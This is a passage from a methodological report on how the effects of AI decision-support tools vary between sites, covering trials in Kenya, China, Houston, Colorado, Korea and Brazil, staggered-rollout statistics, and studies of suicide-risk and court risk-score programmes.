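The centres also learned from one another. The wider label strained staff, so centres looked for quicker ways to review patients. The evaluators think some centres in the second wave may have copied these methods and started reviewing more patients before their own date. This would make the two groups more alike and the estimated effect too small. Later councils would probably do the same if the first four found a quick way to check the summariser's drafts.

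Every VHA centre took part in STORM, so the trial avoids volunteer bias and leaves no VHA centre untested. It is less clear whether the result applies to other health systems, later versions of the algorithm, or patients in the top 1%, whom the trial excluded because they always had the label. The published results also give only one effect for all 140 centres. An average centre had about 85 patients in the labelled group, of whom about six died, which is too few to estimate the effect there reliably. Together, however, the 140 results could have shown whether the effect varied widely between centres.

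### Both arms in every clinic

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, examined how the effect of an AI assistant varied between sites. They tested AI Consult, which uses the language model GPT-4o, in 16 clinics that the private provider Penda Health runs in and around Nairobi. The assistant read each patient's record as the clinician filled it in, gave advice, and showed a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a problem it had found. The clinicians were clinical officers, who train for three years and deliver much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers randomly assigned 52 of them to use the assistant and 51 to use the same record system without it.

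The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. This measures the outcome of the whole service, not the assistant's own failure rate. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the assistant and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

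On those raw figures, the odds of failure were 1.08 times as high with the assistant as without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, they were 0.77 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08. The adjusted result suggests a benefit but is also compatible with no benefit. The team had planned a trial large enough to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, so the trial could easily miss a smaller improvement.

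The raw and adjusted results could differ so much because the two groups were spread very unevenly over the clinics, as these five show:

| Clinic | Patients without the assistant | Patients with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Embakasi | 238 | 245 |
| Umoja 1 | 723 | 310 |
| Pipeline | 585 | 90 |
| Kawangware | 24 | 329 |
| Zimmerman | 401 | 1,088 |
| All 16 clinics | 4,654 | 4,693 |

At seven of the 16 clinics, one group had more than twice as many patients as the other, and these seven clinics treated just over half of all the patients. Each clinic had only six or seven participating clinicians on average, so chance could easily give one group most of them, or the busiest ones. Randomising clinicians separately within each clinic would have kept the groups more even.

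Some clinics probably have more treatment failures than others for reasons unrelated to the assistant, such as sicker patients. Zimmerman supplied 23% of the patients with the assistant but only 9% of those without it. If its patients tended to do badly anyway, the raw comparison would blame the assistant. An invented example with two clinics shows how far this can go:

| | Failures without the assistant | Failures with the assistant |
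|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 16 of 400 (4.0%) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 8 of 600 (1.3%) | 1 of 100 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 24 of 1,000 (2.4%) | 31 of 1,100 (2.8%) |

The assistant reduces failures by a quarter at each clinic, but appears to increase them overall because most of its patients attend the clinic where failures are common. A similar imbalance probably explains much of the gap in the Kenyan results. The adjustment was right, but it was based on little information because the trial recorded fewer than two failures per clinician.

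### Sound advice that clinicians often ignored

The same trial gives a partial failure rate for the assistant itself. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 outputs that came with a red alert and judged 91.8% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4.0% neutral, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate. The unsafe or inappropriate outputs included 11 that the panel placed in the worst category.

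The 4.2% rate covers only red alerts, so the review would have missed any serious clinician mistake for which the assistant showed a green signal. The rate is also an average over all the clinics. If the reviewed alerts were split evenly, each clinic would have about 60, including two or three bad ones, which is too few to tell a clinic with a 2% failure rate from one with 6%.

Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinicians' response was justified only 28.4% of the time. So the assistant usually gave good advice when it raised a red alert, and clinicians often failed to act on it properly. That would help explain why a system with a low failure rate had so little measurable effect on patients.

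The assistant had a clearer effect on the notes. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds that the notes contained an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the assistant, and the results for treatment plans and completeness were similar. But clinicians could copy the assistant's suggestions into the record, so better notes are not proof of better care. The trial found no difference in how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly. Similarly, a council that measured only the quality of its case notes could wrongly conclude that its housing service had improved.

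### What a seventeenth clinic could expect

Since clinicians with and without the assistant worked in the same clinics, Agweyu and colleagues could estimate an effect for each clinic, which an ordinary parallel trial that randomised whole clinics would not have allowed. But clinicians with the assistant can share what they learn from it with those without it, which would make its effect look smaller.

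The paper's model gave a pooled odds ratio of 0.76, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 0.50 to 1.12. The estimate favoured the assistant at 14 of the 16 clinics. Tau, the spread of the true effects between sites, was 0.22 on the log-odds scale, which the paper describes as low.

The count of 14 clinics is weaker evidence than it seems. An average clinic had about 12 treatment failures. If these were evenly divided between the two groups, a tau of 0.22 would give the clinic's own result only about an eighth of the weight in its estimate, with the rest coming from the average over all clinics. Most of the estimates are therefore in the same direction partly because the model pulls them all towards that average. If each clinic were judged only on its own data, about five of 16 such clinics would typically seem to do worse with the assistant.

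The published figures also allow a rough prediction interval for a new clinic, which is a further calculation and not one of the trial's own results. On the log scale, the pooled odds ratio is −0.27, and the width of its credible interval implies a standard error of about 0.21. Combining this with tau gives:

$$-0.27 \pm 1.96\sqrt{0.22^2+0.21^2}$$

In odds ratios, the interval runs from about 0.42 to 1.37. Cochrane's multiplier for 16 sites, 2.13 instead of 1.96, would widen it slightly, to between 0.40 and 1.44. At a clinic where 20 patients in 1,000 would have a treatment failure without the assistant, the first interval implies between about 8 and 27 with it. The assistant would have roughly an 18% chance of increasing treatment failures there.

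Tau itself is very uncertain, with a credible interval from 0.01 to 0.67:

| Tau | Odds ratio at a new clinic | Treatment failures per 1,000, if 20 without the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.51 to 1.14 | 10 to 23 |
| 0.22 | 0.42 to 1.37 | 8 to 27 |
| 0.67 | 0.19 to 3.0 | 4 to 58 |

At the highest value for variation between clinics, the assistant could prevent four in five treatment failures at one clinic and almost triple them at another. The trial therefore can't confirm that the effect is similar everywhere, even though its best estimate is that the differences are modest.

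These intervals all apply to clinics like the 16 in the trial. Penda Health's clinics are urban and use the same electronic records, and managers regularly audit clinicians' work. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the assistant might help more in places with lower standards of care, where there is more to improve. It might also help less there, because it can advise only on what clinicians enter in the record. The assistant used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and Agweyu and colleagues treat their results as a benchmark for that time.

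### Stroke care in 77 hospitals and in four

The trial with the clearest benefit for patients was GOLDEN BRIDGE II in China, reported in *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding and Jing, 2026). In the trial, 38 hospitals received a system for patients with ischaemic stroke, which is caused by a blocked artery, and 39 continued as usual. The system analysed brain scans, classified the cause of the stroke and recommended treatment. The trial enrolled 21,603 patients between January 2021 and June 2023.

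Within three months, 2.9% of patients in the hospitals with the system had a new stroke or heart attack or died of vascular disease, compared with 3.9% in the other hospitals. The adjusted hazard ratio, which compares how quickly such events occur in the two groups, was 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.93). The difference persisted after a year. A separate hospital-level analysis found that the system reduced the proportion of patients with an event by about one percentage point. This is a useful check because the lottery assigned whole hospitals.

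It is less clear how the system achieved this. New vascular events fell by about a quarter, but patients in the hospitals with the system received only slightly more of the recommended elements of care (91.4%, against 89.8% elsewhere). Rates of disability and death from any cause did not differ significantly. Physicians in these hospitals were also trained in the system, according to BMJ Group's *Offers a more efficient and scalable method for improving stroke care*, so a hospital that bought the software without the training might not get the same result.

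Several of the physicians who rated the paper for KT+, a service at McMaster University, doubted whether its findings would apply elsewhere. One expected the greatest benefit where doctors often depart from guidelines or where care varies a lot. The trial's 77 hospitals probably differed in these respects, but each was in only one group, so the trial can't show how the effect varied from one hospital to another. However, if results varied much more among the 38 hospitals with the system than among the 39 without it, the system probably helped some hospitals more than others.

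*Rationale and design of the GOLDEN BRIDGE II* (2023) describes randomly assigning 80 hospitals, but the results cover 77. If three hospitals left after learning their group, the groups may be slightly less comparable than random assignment made them, although losing three out of 80 is unlikely to explain the whole benefit.

*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports a stepped-wedge trial in Houston of software that checks scans for a blocked major artery and alerts the stroke team by phone. Four hospitals switched it on one at a time, six weeks apart. Among 243 patients who had a clot removed, the time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell by 11.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2), from a typical time of about 100 minutes. The trial's main weakness was its small size.

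The main analysis had no term for calendar time, so it was close to a before-and-after comparison. When the team added a steady trend over the months, the estimate hardly changed (11.3 minutes), but the interval widened to between 0.5 and 22.1 minutes.

The lottery itself provides little of the evidence for this result. The team put the academic hospital last because its many trainees needed more time to prepare, which left only three hospitals to draw and six possible orders. A statistical test that relied on the lottery alone could not produce a p-value below one in six. The reported p-value, below 0.01, depends on the modelling assumption that patients before and after the switch were otherwise comparable. The fall in deaths from 31% to 13% casts some doubt on that assumption, because it is far larger than a reduction of 11 minutes would suggest. The team notes that the patients may have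 differed in other ways, such as where their clots were.

The four hospitals ranged from a large academic centre to smaller ones without trainee doctors. But they belonged to one health system and shared the same electronic records and stroke procedures, and some physicians worked at more than one. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues point out that the hospitals' starting time of 100 minutes was close to the typical time in two large national groups of hospitals. That is reassuring, but hospitals can have the same average for different reasons, and a faster alert won't remove a delay caused by a shortage of operating staff.

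The Houston team also had some of what it needed to calculate a failure rate for the software. For months before each hospital's start date, the software received the hospital's scans with its alerts turned off, a practice called silent running. The team used this time to get the transmission of scans working, and relied on earlier studies for the software's accuracy. Its own results cover only patients who had the procedure, so they leave out false alarms and any blocked artery that both the software and the doctors missed.

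### A trial inside one benefits agency

Outside health care, the closest example is a trial at the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment, reported in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built a tool for adjudicators, the officials who decide whether someone who has left a job qualifies for unemployment benefits. When part of a claim is unclear, the adjudicator sends questions to the claimant or the employer. The tool uses two small language models, trained on the agency's past cases, to suggest topics and draft those questions.

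Eight adjudicators worked through copies of 200 old claims, alternating between weeks with the tool and weeks without it. A lottery determined which condition each adjudicator started with. Members of the agency's quality assurance team then compared pairs of questionnaires without knowing who or what had written them.

During the trial, adjudicators who used the tool produced questionnaires of about the same quality as colleagues who worked without it, and saved an average of four seconds. The tool looked better when compared with the questionnaires that the agency had originally sent. Reviewers preferred the tool's unedited drafts in 54% of comparisons and the originals in 31%, and all eight adjudicators called the tool useful. An agency with only this evidence might well have bought it. But reviewers also preferred the questionnaires that adjudicators wrote without the tool during the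 trial to the originals, by 56% to 26%.

Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations for the improvement without the tool. The volunteers may have been better than the average adjudicator, they were not rushing to clear a backlog, and they knew that someone would assess their work. Any of these could also affect the first councils in a rollout. If evaluators compared the summariser's notes with last year's files, they could credit the software with an improvement that officers would have made anyway. Comparing the notes with those from councils still waiting for the system would avoid this error, provided that assessors mark both sets in the same way.

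The paper also suggests that the tool may reduce differences between adjudicators. Two of them said it often helped them find new topics, and reviewers strongly preferred what these two wrote with the tool. Without it, their work had been weaker than their colleagues'. This possibility is worth investigating, but the evidence comes from two people, whom the researchers grouped using a survey they answered after using the tool.

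Colorado was the only site, so the study also doesn't show how results would differ at another agency. The US Department of Labor and the researchers chose Colorado partly because its managers were willing to give staff time to the project and it had a secure computing system that could run the models. The trial doesn't show how much those advantages mattered. The reviewers compared questionnaires rather than decisions, so it is also unknown whether either set of questions would have led to fewer wrong refusals.

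### Two trials without results yet

Two stepped-wedge trials that have not yet reported results handle differences between sites in opposite ways. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes VITAL-MD, a South Korean trial whose hospitals were chosen because they were alike. It tests software that uses four vital signs to predict a cardiac arrest within 24 hours. The four teaching hospitals each have about 850 beds, and their ward emergency teams work similar hours. The hospitals switched to using the software between April 2025 and March 2026, and the first results are due in 2027.

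Using similar hospitals reduces the variation that could hide an effect, but even a clear result will apply mainly to large Korean teaching hospitals. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that four hospitals will give only an imprecise estimate of how much sites differ. The lottery had 24 possible orders, so a test based on it alone could reach a p-value of about 0.04 at best. The planned sample is large enough to detect a 40% fall in cardiac arrests among high-risk patients, from 6.7% to 4.0%, but the trial could easily miss a smaller benefit.

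Even these hospitals use different alert thresholds, which the team set so that staff at each one would receive about as many alerts as they were used to. The same risk score could therefore trigger an alert in one hospital but not in another. The main analysis covers only patients who cross their hospital's threshold, so the group under study is also defined differently at each site. The software calculated and stored scores from the beginning but hid them from staff until the switch. Analysts can use these scores to apply a common threshold to all four hospitals and see how much the choice of threshold matters.

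VITAL-MD addresses another gap in the evidence on whether results generalise, because all four of its Korean hospitals are new to the AI warning software it tests. Kim and colleagues describe two earlier multi-site trials of AI warnings for hospital patients, which took place largely in the organisations that had developed the systems. One found no benefit and the other found fewer deaths. Some of VITAL-MD's investigators work for VUNO, which makes the software, but independent statisticians will analyse the results.

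The LuAna trial in Brazil, by contrast, was designed to include varied sites. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* (da Silva, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan for public, private and charitable health centres in nine cities to adopt a tool that helps general practitioners read chest X-rays. The cities join in three batches and switch to the tool in random order within each batch. Some centres photograph printed films with a phone and others capture the image from a screen, which could easily affect how often the software fails. The protocol gives January 2027 as the expected date for results.

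LuAna should measure both the tool's failure rate and its effect. Specialist radiologists will read every X-ray without seeing the readings of the general practitioner or the software. Researchers can then check the software against the specialists, and compare the doctors' accuracy with and without the software. They have fixed the model and its thresholds for the whole trial. Their analysis includes a term for the time since each city switched, so it does not assume that the effect stays constant.

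After the switch, doctors must still record their own reading before the software shows its answer. LuAna can therefore measure how well doctors perform unaided after months of using AI, which most stepped-wedge trials do not. If those first readings improve, doctors may be learning from the tool. If they get worse, doctors may be losing skill, or making less effort because they know help is coming.

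da Silva and colleagues also plan to compare different types of site. Nine cities are very few for this. By Cochrane's rule of thumb of ten sites for each characteristic, they don't quite support a test of even one. The trial is more likely to show that results differ between cities than to explain why. Comparisons of individual X-rays, such as photographed films against screen captures, should be more informative, at least where doctors in the same city use both methods.

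### Which trials reported results by site

Of the four completed trials with more than one site, the Kenyan one provides by far the most information about differences between them:

| Trial | Sites | What the lottery decided | Results by site | Check of the system's own output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | 140 medical centres | When each centre widened the label | One effect for all centres | From earlier studies |
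| Kenya | 16 clinics | Which clinicians had the assistant | An effect for each clinic, and tau | 1,000 red alerts, all clinics together |
| GOLDEN BRIDGE II | 77 hospitals | Which hospitals had the system | One overall effect in the paper's abstract | None in the abstract |
| Houston | 4 hospitals | The order of three hospitals | Patient numbers by hospital, but one effect | From earlier studies |
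| Colorado | 1 agency | The weeks in which each adjudicator had the tool | No second site to compare | Blind comparison of unedited drafts |

The completed trials include about 75,000 patients and claims, but none gives the AI system's failure rate at each site. They would therefore be little help to a council that wanted to know how often such a system would make mistakes in its own cases.

Evaluators could fix much of this by publishing one more table. For each site, it would list the number of cases and bad outcomes with and without the system, how many outputs assessors checked, and how many of those failed. Where numbers are so small that they might identify someone, evaluators could publish estimates and standard errors instead. The Kenyan paper's list of patients by clinic takes up only 16 lines, and without it nobody outside the trial could have seen how unevenly the two groups were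 spread across clinics.

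## Rollouts that were not randomised

Most public bodies get an AI system when they ask for it, when a supplier can fit them in, or when a minister wants to announce a rollout, so the order is not random. The keenest councils may go first, and they may already be improving faster than the rest.

Suppose four keen councils adopt the summariser at the start of period 3, while the other 16 wait.

| Bad notes per 1,000 | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
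|---|---|---|---|
| Four early adopters | 70 | 66 | 60 |
| 16 waiting councils | 72 | 71 | 70 |

The early adopters' rate of bad notes fell from 66 to 60 per 1,000, so the summariser's estimated effect in a before-after comparison is the whole fall of 6. Difference-in-differences subtracts the waiting councils' fall of 1 over the same period, which leaves 5. But the early adopters' rate was already falling by 4 per period. If that trend had continued without the system, their rate would have reached 62, so the summariser prevented only 2 bad notes per 1,000.

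A department may also send the system first to councils that are struggling. Suppose a council normally files 60 bad notes per 1,000, files 80 per 1,000 while half its officers are ill, and then adopts the summariser. When the officers return, the rate falls back to 60, and the software appears to have prevented 20 bad notes per 1,000. Extending the earlier trend would exaggerate the error by predicting a rate of 100. Evaluators therefore need to find out why each council started when it did before they choose a correction.

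### The parallel-trends assumption

Difference-in-differences gives the right answer if the adopting sites, without the system, would have changed by the same amount as the waiting ones. This is the parallel-trends assumption. Kennedy-Shaffer (2024), in *A Generalized Difference-in-Differences Estimator for Randomized Stepped-Wedge and Observational Staggered Adoption Settings*, requires it for every pair of sites and every pair of periods. In symbols:

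$$E[\Delta Y_{i}(0)]=E[\Delta Y_{i'}(0)]$$

Here $Y(0)$ is the outcome without the system, $\Delta$ is its change from one period to a later one, *E* is the expected value, and *i* and *i′* are two sites. The assumption allows the sites to start at different levels. Random start dates imply parallel trends on average, but in an unrandomised rollout the evaluator has to argue that the trends are parallel. Data can cast doubt on this assumption but can't prove it, because nobody can observe the outcome an adopting site would have had without the system.

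Evaluators usually check whether the trends were parallel before anyone adopted the system. In the example, the early adopters improved by 3 per 1,000 more than the others between periods 1 and 2, which should worry an evaluator, but a real sample might be too small to reveal it. If assessors mark 200 notes per council in each period, the gap between the two trends has a standard error of about 14 per 1,000 from sampling alone. A significance test would detect a true gap of 3 per 1,000 barely more often than it would give a false positive. Even with 2,000 notes per council, it would detect the gap only about 10% of the time.

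Evaluators can also measure an outcome the system shouldn't affect, such as mistakes in letters that officers still write by hand. If these mistakes also fall among early adopters, better management probably explains part of the improvement in case notes.

Trends can also be parallel on one scale but not on another. Suppose bad notes fall from 40 to 30 per 1,000 at waiting councils and from 80 to 65 at adopting councils. If the adopters' rate would also have fallen by 10 without the system, it would have reached 70, so the system prevented 5 bad notes per 1,000. If it would instead have fallen by a quarter, as the waiting councils' rate did, it would have reached 60, so the system added 5. A lottery reduces this problem because it tends to give both groups similar starting levels.

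### Which sites make a fair comparison

Kennedy-Shaffer breaks a staggered rollout down into comparisons of two sites over two periods. Each takes the first site's change and subtracts the second's. If trends are parallel, and there is no spillover or anticipation, the result depends on which site has the system and when:

| First site | Second site | What the comparison estimates |
|---|---|---|
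| Starts using the system | Still waiting | The effect at the first site |
| Starts using the system | Already using it | The effect at the first site, minus any change in the effect at the second |
| Already using the system | Still waiting | Any change in the effect at the first site |
| Still waiting | Still waiting | Zero |

The plan for the 20 councils contains 2,850 such comparisons. In 560 of them, one council starts while the other waits, and in another 560, one starts while the other already has the system. The second group can mislead when the effect changes with exposure time, which made a harmful system look helpful in the earlier two-site example. Waiting sites are safer controls because the system hasn't yet affected their results. Comparisons between two waiting sites are also useful because a result far from zero is evidence against parallel trends.

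In Kennedy-Shaffer's method, the evaluator chooses an effect to estimate and states how effects may vary. The method then finds the weighted combination of comparisons that estimates this effect without bias and with the least variance. For some choices no such combination exists, so it's better to check this before the rollout.

Waiting sites can still be poor controls if the reason they are waiting also affects their results. A council that never adopts the summariser may have no money for new software, and the same shortage may be making its notes worse. Evaluators can restrict the comparison to councils that eventually adopt, but they then have less data and no controls once the last council starts.

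### Planning the study as an imitation of a trial

In *Emulating Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials to Evaluate Health Policies and Interventions*, Lu, Gonsalves and colleagues (2026) propose that researchers first describe the stepped-wedge trial they would have run if they could, then match each part of it as closely as the real rollout allows. Earlier proposals of this kind treated each adoption date as the start of its own small parallel trial. Lu and colleagues keep all the sites on one calendar, which makes it easier to account for changes over time that affect every site.

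Their plan has eight components. Evaluators of the summariser might fill them in like this:

| Component | Decision for the councils |
|---|---|
| Eligibility | Which councils, and which interviews within them |
| Treatment strategies | "Having the system" means that every housing officer has a working login |
| Assignment | How councils got their start dates, and how the analysis will make up for the missing lottery |
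| Follow-up | The first and last dates, and any training weeks to leave out |
| Outcomes | Bad notes per 1,000, with the same marking everywhere |
| Causal contrast | The average effect over the first 20 weeks at councils that adopted |
| Assumptions | Parallel trends, no spillover and no anticipation, but an effect that may change with exposure time |
| Analysis | The comparisons, adjustments and margins of error |

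Researchers can also use the trial they are imitating to estimate how much statistical power they would lose by making a more cautious comparison. In 2021, twenty US states offered prize draws to people who got a first dose of a Covid-19 vaccine. Lu and colleagues calculated the power to detect a rise of 0.33 percentage points in weekly vaccinations in the Midwest. The power was 78% with all the region's states, 61% with only four well-matched control states, and 38% with only the states that ran lotteries. An evaluator who trusted only the last comparison would miss a real effect of that size more often than not. These figures come from formulas for randomised trials, so they are rough guides to an unrandomised study.

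Lu and colleagues conclude that in some settings neither a stepped-wedge trial nor an imitation of one would work well. Their example is the vaccine mandates that some states imposed on their own employees. The mandates differed in whom they covered and how strictly states enforced them, and some states later withdrew theirs. Earlier studies had measured vaccination among all adults, most of whom were not state employees, so any effect would have been small compared with ordinary variation. One analysis also looked at vaccinations in the following season. By then other policies had changed, and the gaps between states' start dates were short compared with the follow-up.

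A lottery would have removed the bias in who went first, but it wouldn't have made the mandates alike or the outcome more relevant. A department would have similar problems if it let each council decide what "using the summariser" meant, then measured the effect by counting homeless families in each town a year later.

Specifying a hypothetical trial doesn't make the real start dates any more random. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't show whether an adjustment has worked. The framework is mainly useful for exposing weak comparisons before anyone publishes results from them.

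### Fewer deaths after hospital alerts

In July 2026 RWJBarnabas Health (2026), a hospital group in New Jersey, announced the results of a study of the Epic Deterioration Index, published in the journal *NEJM AI*. The index uses vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age to estimate how likely a patient is to get suddenly worse. The software updates the score every 15 minutes and alerts a rapid response team when a patient reaches the highest-risk category. The study covered 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals, and the death rate was 23.1% before the alerts were in use and 18.6% afterwards.

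The start dates were at least partly staggered. The group's academic medical centre had the alerts first, and its staff refined them and trained clinicians before a rapid rollout to the other ten hospitals. Those ten could have served as controls while they waited, but the group's announcement and Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* both describe a comparison of patients before and after the alerts. Neither mentions a control group of waiting hospitals or gives results by hospital.

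After adjustment for patients' risk, the odds of death were 18% lower. Applied to the original death rate, that is a fall of 3.3 percentage points, to about 19.8%, compared with an unadjusted fall of 4.5 points. So the later patients seem to have been at somewhat lower risk already. Adjustment can correct for the risks that hospitals record, but not for a general improvement in care over the same period.

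The alerts could also change who counts as high-risk. Suppose 231 of 1,000 high-risk patients die. Nurses then start taking vital signs more often, which brings another 330 patients with milder illness over the threshold. If 5% of them die, the death rate among high-risk patients falls from 23.1% to 18.6%, although nobody's chance of survival has changed. Risk adjustment would remove some of this difference, but perhaps not all.

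Rapid response team activations rose from 25.3% to 37.5% of high-risk hospital stays after the change, or about 12 extra stays in every 100. If the patients in those extra stays would otherwise have died at the average rate of 23.1%, saving all of them would have prevented about 2.8 deaths per 100 stays, which is less than the fall of 3.3. The extra visits may have gone to sicker patients than average, and earlier visits may have helped others. The researchers credit the whole package, including staff education and greater awareness, so a hospital that only switched on the alerts might see a smaller benefit.

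*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* evaluates alerts based on the same index, but without using hospitals still waiting for the alerts as a comparison. It compares patients whose scores fell just above the alert threshold with those just below it. These patients should be nearly alike, so a sudden jump in outcomes at the threshold probably comes from the alerts. This design, called regression discontinuity, avoids the problem of calendar time. But it estimates the effect only for patients near the threshold, and this study took place in four units of one academic hospital.

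Waiting hospitals served as controls in a study of another warning system, led by Gabriel Escobar. HealthDay reported that it covered 43,949 hospital stays in which a patient reached the alert threshold. The system was operational for 15,487 of them and had not yet been deployed at the hospital for the other 28,462. The adjusted risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower with the system. This is a fairer comparison than New Jersey's because some hospitals were still waiting while others had the system, and patients in both groups had to reach the same threshold. However, the programme also added rapid response staff and reorganised their work, according to *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026). The software's own contribution is therefore unclear.

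Kim, Yoo and colleagues studied the staggered rollout of software that predicts cardiac arrests on general wards. The three South Korean hospitals that adopted it had no rapid response teams and added no staff for the rollout. Among 164,761 admissions, the adjusted rate of cardiac arrest was 21% lower after the hospitals adopted the software (rate ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.96), and the death rate was 15% lower.

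The three start dates were too close together for the staggering to help much. The period when some hospitals had the software and others did not lasted only from 2023 to February 2024, so the main analysis did not adjust for calendar year. As a check, the team matched patients by hospital and year, but this still compares patients before and after their hospital's switch, only over a shorter time. The matched estimate for cardiac arrests was similar but very uncertain (0.73, from 0.40 to 1.32).

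A national disruption of health care in 2024 is the most obvious rival explanation. It overlapped almost entirely with the period after adoption at the hospital that supplied 44% of the admissions with the software. The team argues that a single event could hardly explain better outcomes at three hospitals with different start dates. That argument would be stronger if one hospital had still been without the software during the disruption, but all three had it by March 2024, so any later national change would have affected only their "after" periods. The randomised VITAL-MD trial of cardiac-arrest software from the same company will be better able to separate the effect of software from that of national events.

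### A suicide-risk programme

When no waiting sites are available, evaluators can sometimes find a comparison group inside each site. The Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm to identify the 0.1% of its patients at highest risk of suicide. In a programme called REACH VET, staff then contact these patients and coordinate their care. *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) compared these patients from 2017 to 2021 with patients just below the cut-off, who were in the top 0.3% but not the top 0.1%. It made the same comparison among similar patients in 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed.

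REACH VET's algorithm selected the top group because its suicide risk was higher. The group's suicide hazard over six months was already 1.40 times that of the comparison group before the programme, and 1.65 times during it. The 1.65 alone is therefore not evidence that REACH VET was harming people. Dividing 1.65 by 1.40 gives the difference-in-differences estimate, a hazard ratio of 1.18 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.69).

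A before-after reading would use only the top group, and its answer would depend on what was happening to suicide among all high-risk veterans. Two sets of invented rates that fit the published ratios lead to opposite conclusions:

| Suicides per 100,000 in six months | Before | During the programme | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| If suicide was becoming less common: top group | 280 | 248 | −11% |
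| Comparison group | 200 | 150 | −25% |
| If suicide was becoming more common: top group | 280 | 396 | +41% |
| Comparison group | 200 | 240 | +20% |

A before-after study would conclude that REACH VET prevented suicides in the first case and caused them in the second. The difference-in-differences estimate is 1.18 in both cases.

The study had 266,246 observations but only 566 suicides within six months. That estimate is therefore compatible with a 17% reduction in the hazard as well as a large increase, and doesn't show that the programme failed. The estimates over 12 and 24 months were 1.25 and 0.92, and neither was clearly different from 1. Dent and colleagues calculated that detecting a 10% difference over 12 months would require about 1.4 million patients, more than five times as many as they had. An earlier evaluation had found fewer non-fatal suicide attempts. There were many more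 deaths from any cause, for which the six-month hazard ratio was 1.03 (0.93 to 1.15), making a big overall benefit unlikely.

The estimate also assumes that the ratio of 1.40 would have stayed the same without REACH VET. If doctors also began to pay more attention to patients just below the cut-off, perhaps because of what they learned from the programme, the comparison would understate the programme's benefit. The analysis pools data from the whole health system, so it can't show whether some medical centres did better than others.

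### One risk score in Kentucky's courts

Kentucky changed how its judges used a risk score in 2011. Such scores are essentially checklists that add up points for facts such as an earlier conviction. Albright (2019) notes in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* that courts in 49 US states used them and that the items varied between states and counties. Kentucky's judges all worked with the same risk score, which makes it easier to see differences in how they used it.

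From June 2011, a new policy required judges to consider the score when they set bail and recommended that they not demand money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants. *Roadblock to Reform*, by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac for the American Constitution Society, reports that the share of these defendants released before trial rose from 63% to 67%. It would have risen to 100% if judges had always followed the recommendation. The median judge released only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail.

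Whether Kentuckians stayed in jail also depended on where they lived, according to the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice*, which found that judges still required money bail in nearly 60% of cases. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes research finding that the reform increased racial disparities, because judges were more likely to ignore advice to be lenient for Black defendants than for similar white ones.

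Differences between counties can produce a racial gap even when every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose two counties each have 1,000 defendants whom the score recommends for release without money bail. In the first, 100 are Black and 900 are white, and judges follow the advice for 80% of each group. In the second, 500 are Black and 500 are white, and judges follow it for 40% of each group. Across both counties, 66% of white defendants and 47% of Black defendants get the recommended release. Training judges to treat defendants alike wouldn't close this gap, but persuading the second county's judges to follow the advice more often might. Courts can't tell from a statewide average which remedy they need.

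The policy began across the whole state at once, so no county was still waiting for it and could serve as a control. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, therefore compared types of case, much as Dent and colleagues compared tiers of risk. From June 2011, only low- and moderate-risk cases got a recommendation of leniency. The two groups showed no sign of different trends beforehand. After the change, decisions not to set money bail rose by about 50% in low- and moderate-risk cases relative to high-risk ones. This is compatible with the small rise in releases, because defendants who can pay money bail are released anyway.

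That 50% could combine two effects, since the policy both introduced recommendations and made judges look at the scores. To separate them, Albright used the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. Comparing the jump in judges' decisions at that boundary before and after the policy suggested that judges had already been using the risk levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, Albright found that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases close to the high-risk cut-off. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows official advice takes less of the blame if a released defendant commits a crime.

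*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) cites several studies, based on interviews and observation in other courts, in which staff also had mixed opinions of risk scores and some relied on them much more than others. Public bodies with newer systems could see the same uneven use. Albright's result suggests that one cause is whether a score comes with advice, which evaluators can record. Kentucky calculated its score the same way before and after June 2011, but judges decided differently once advice came with it. If one benefit office shows staff a fraud score and another shows the same score with the words "recommend refusal", the two offices are using different configurations, and evaluators should not expect the same effect from both.

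## Audits of one system's errors at several sites

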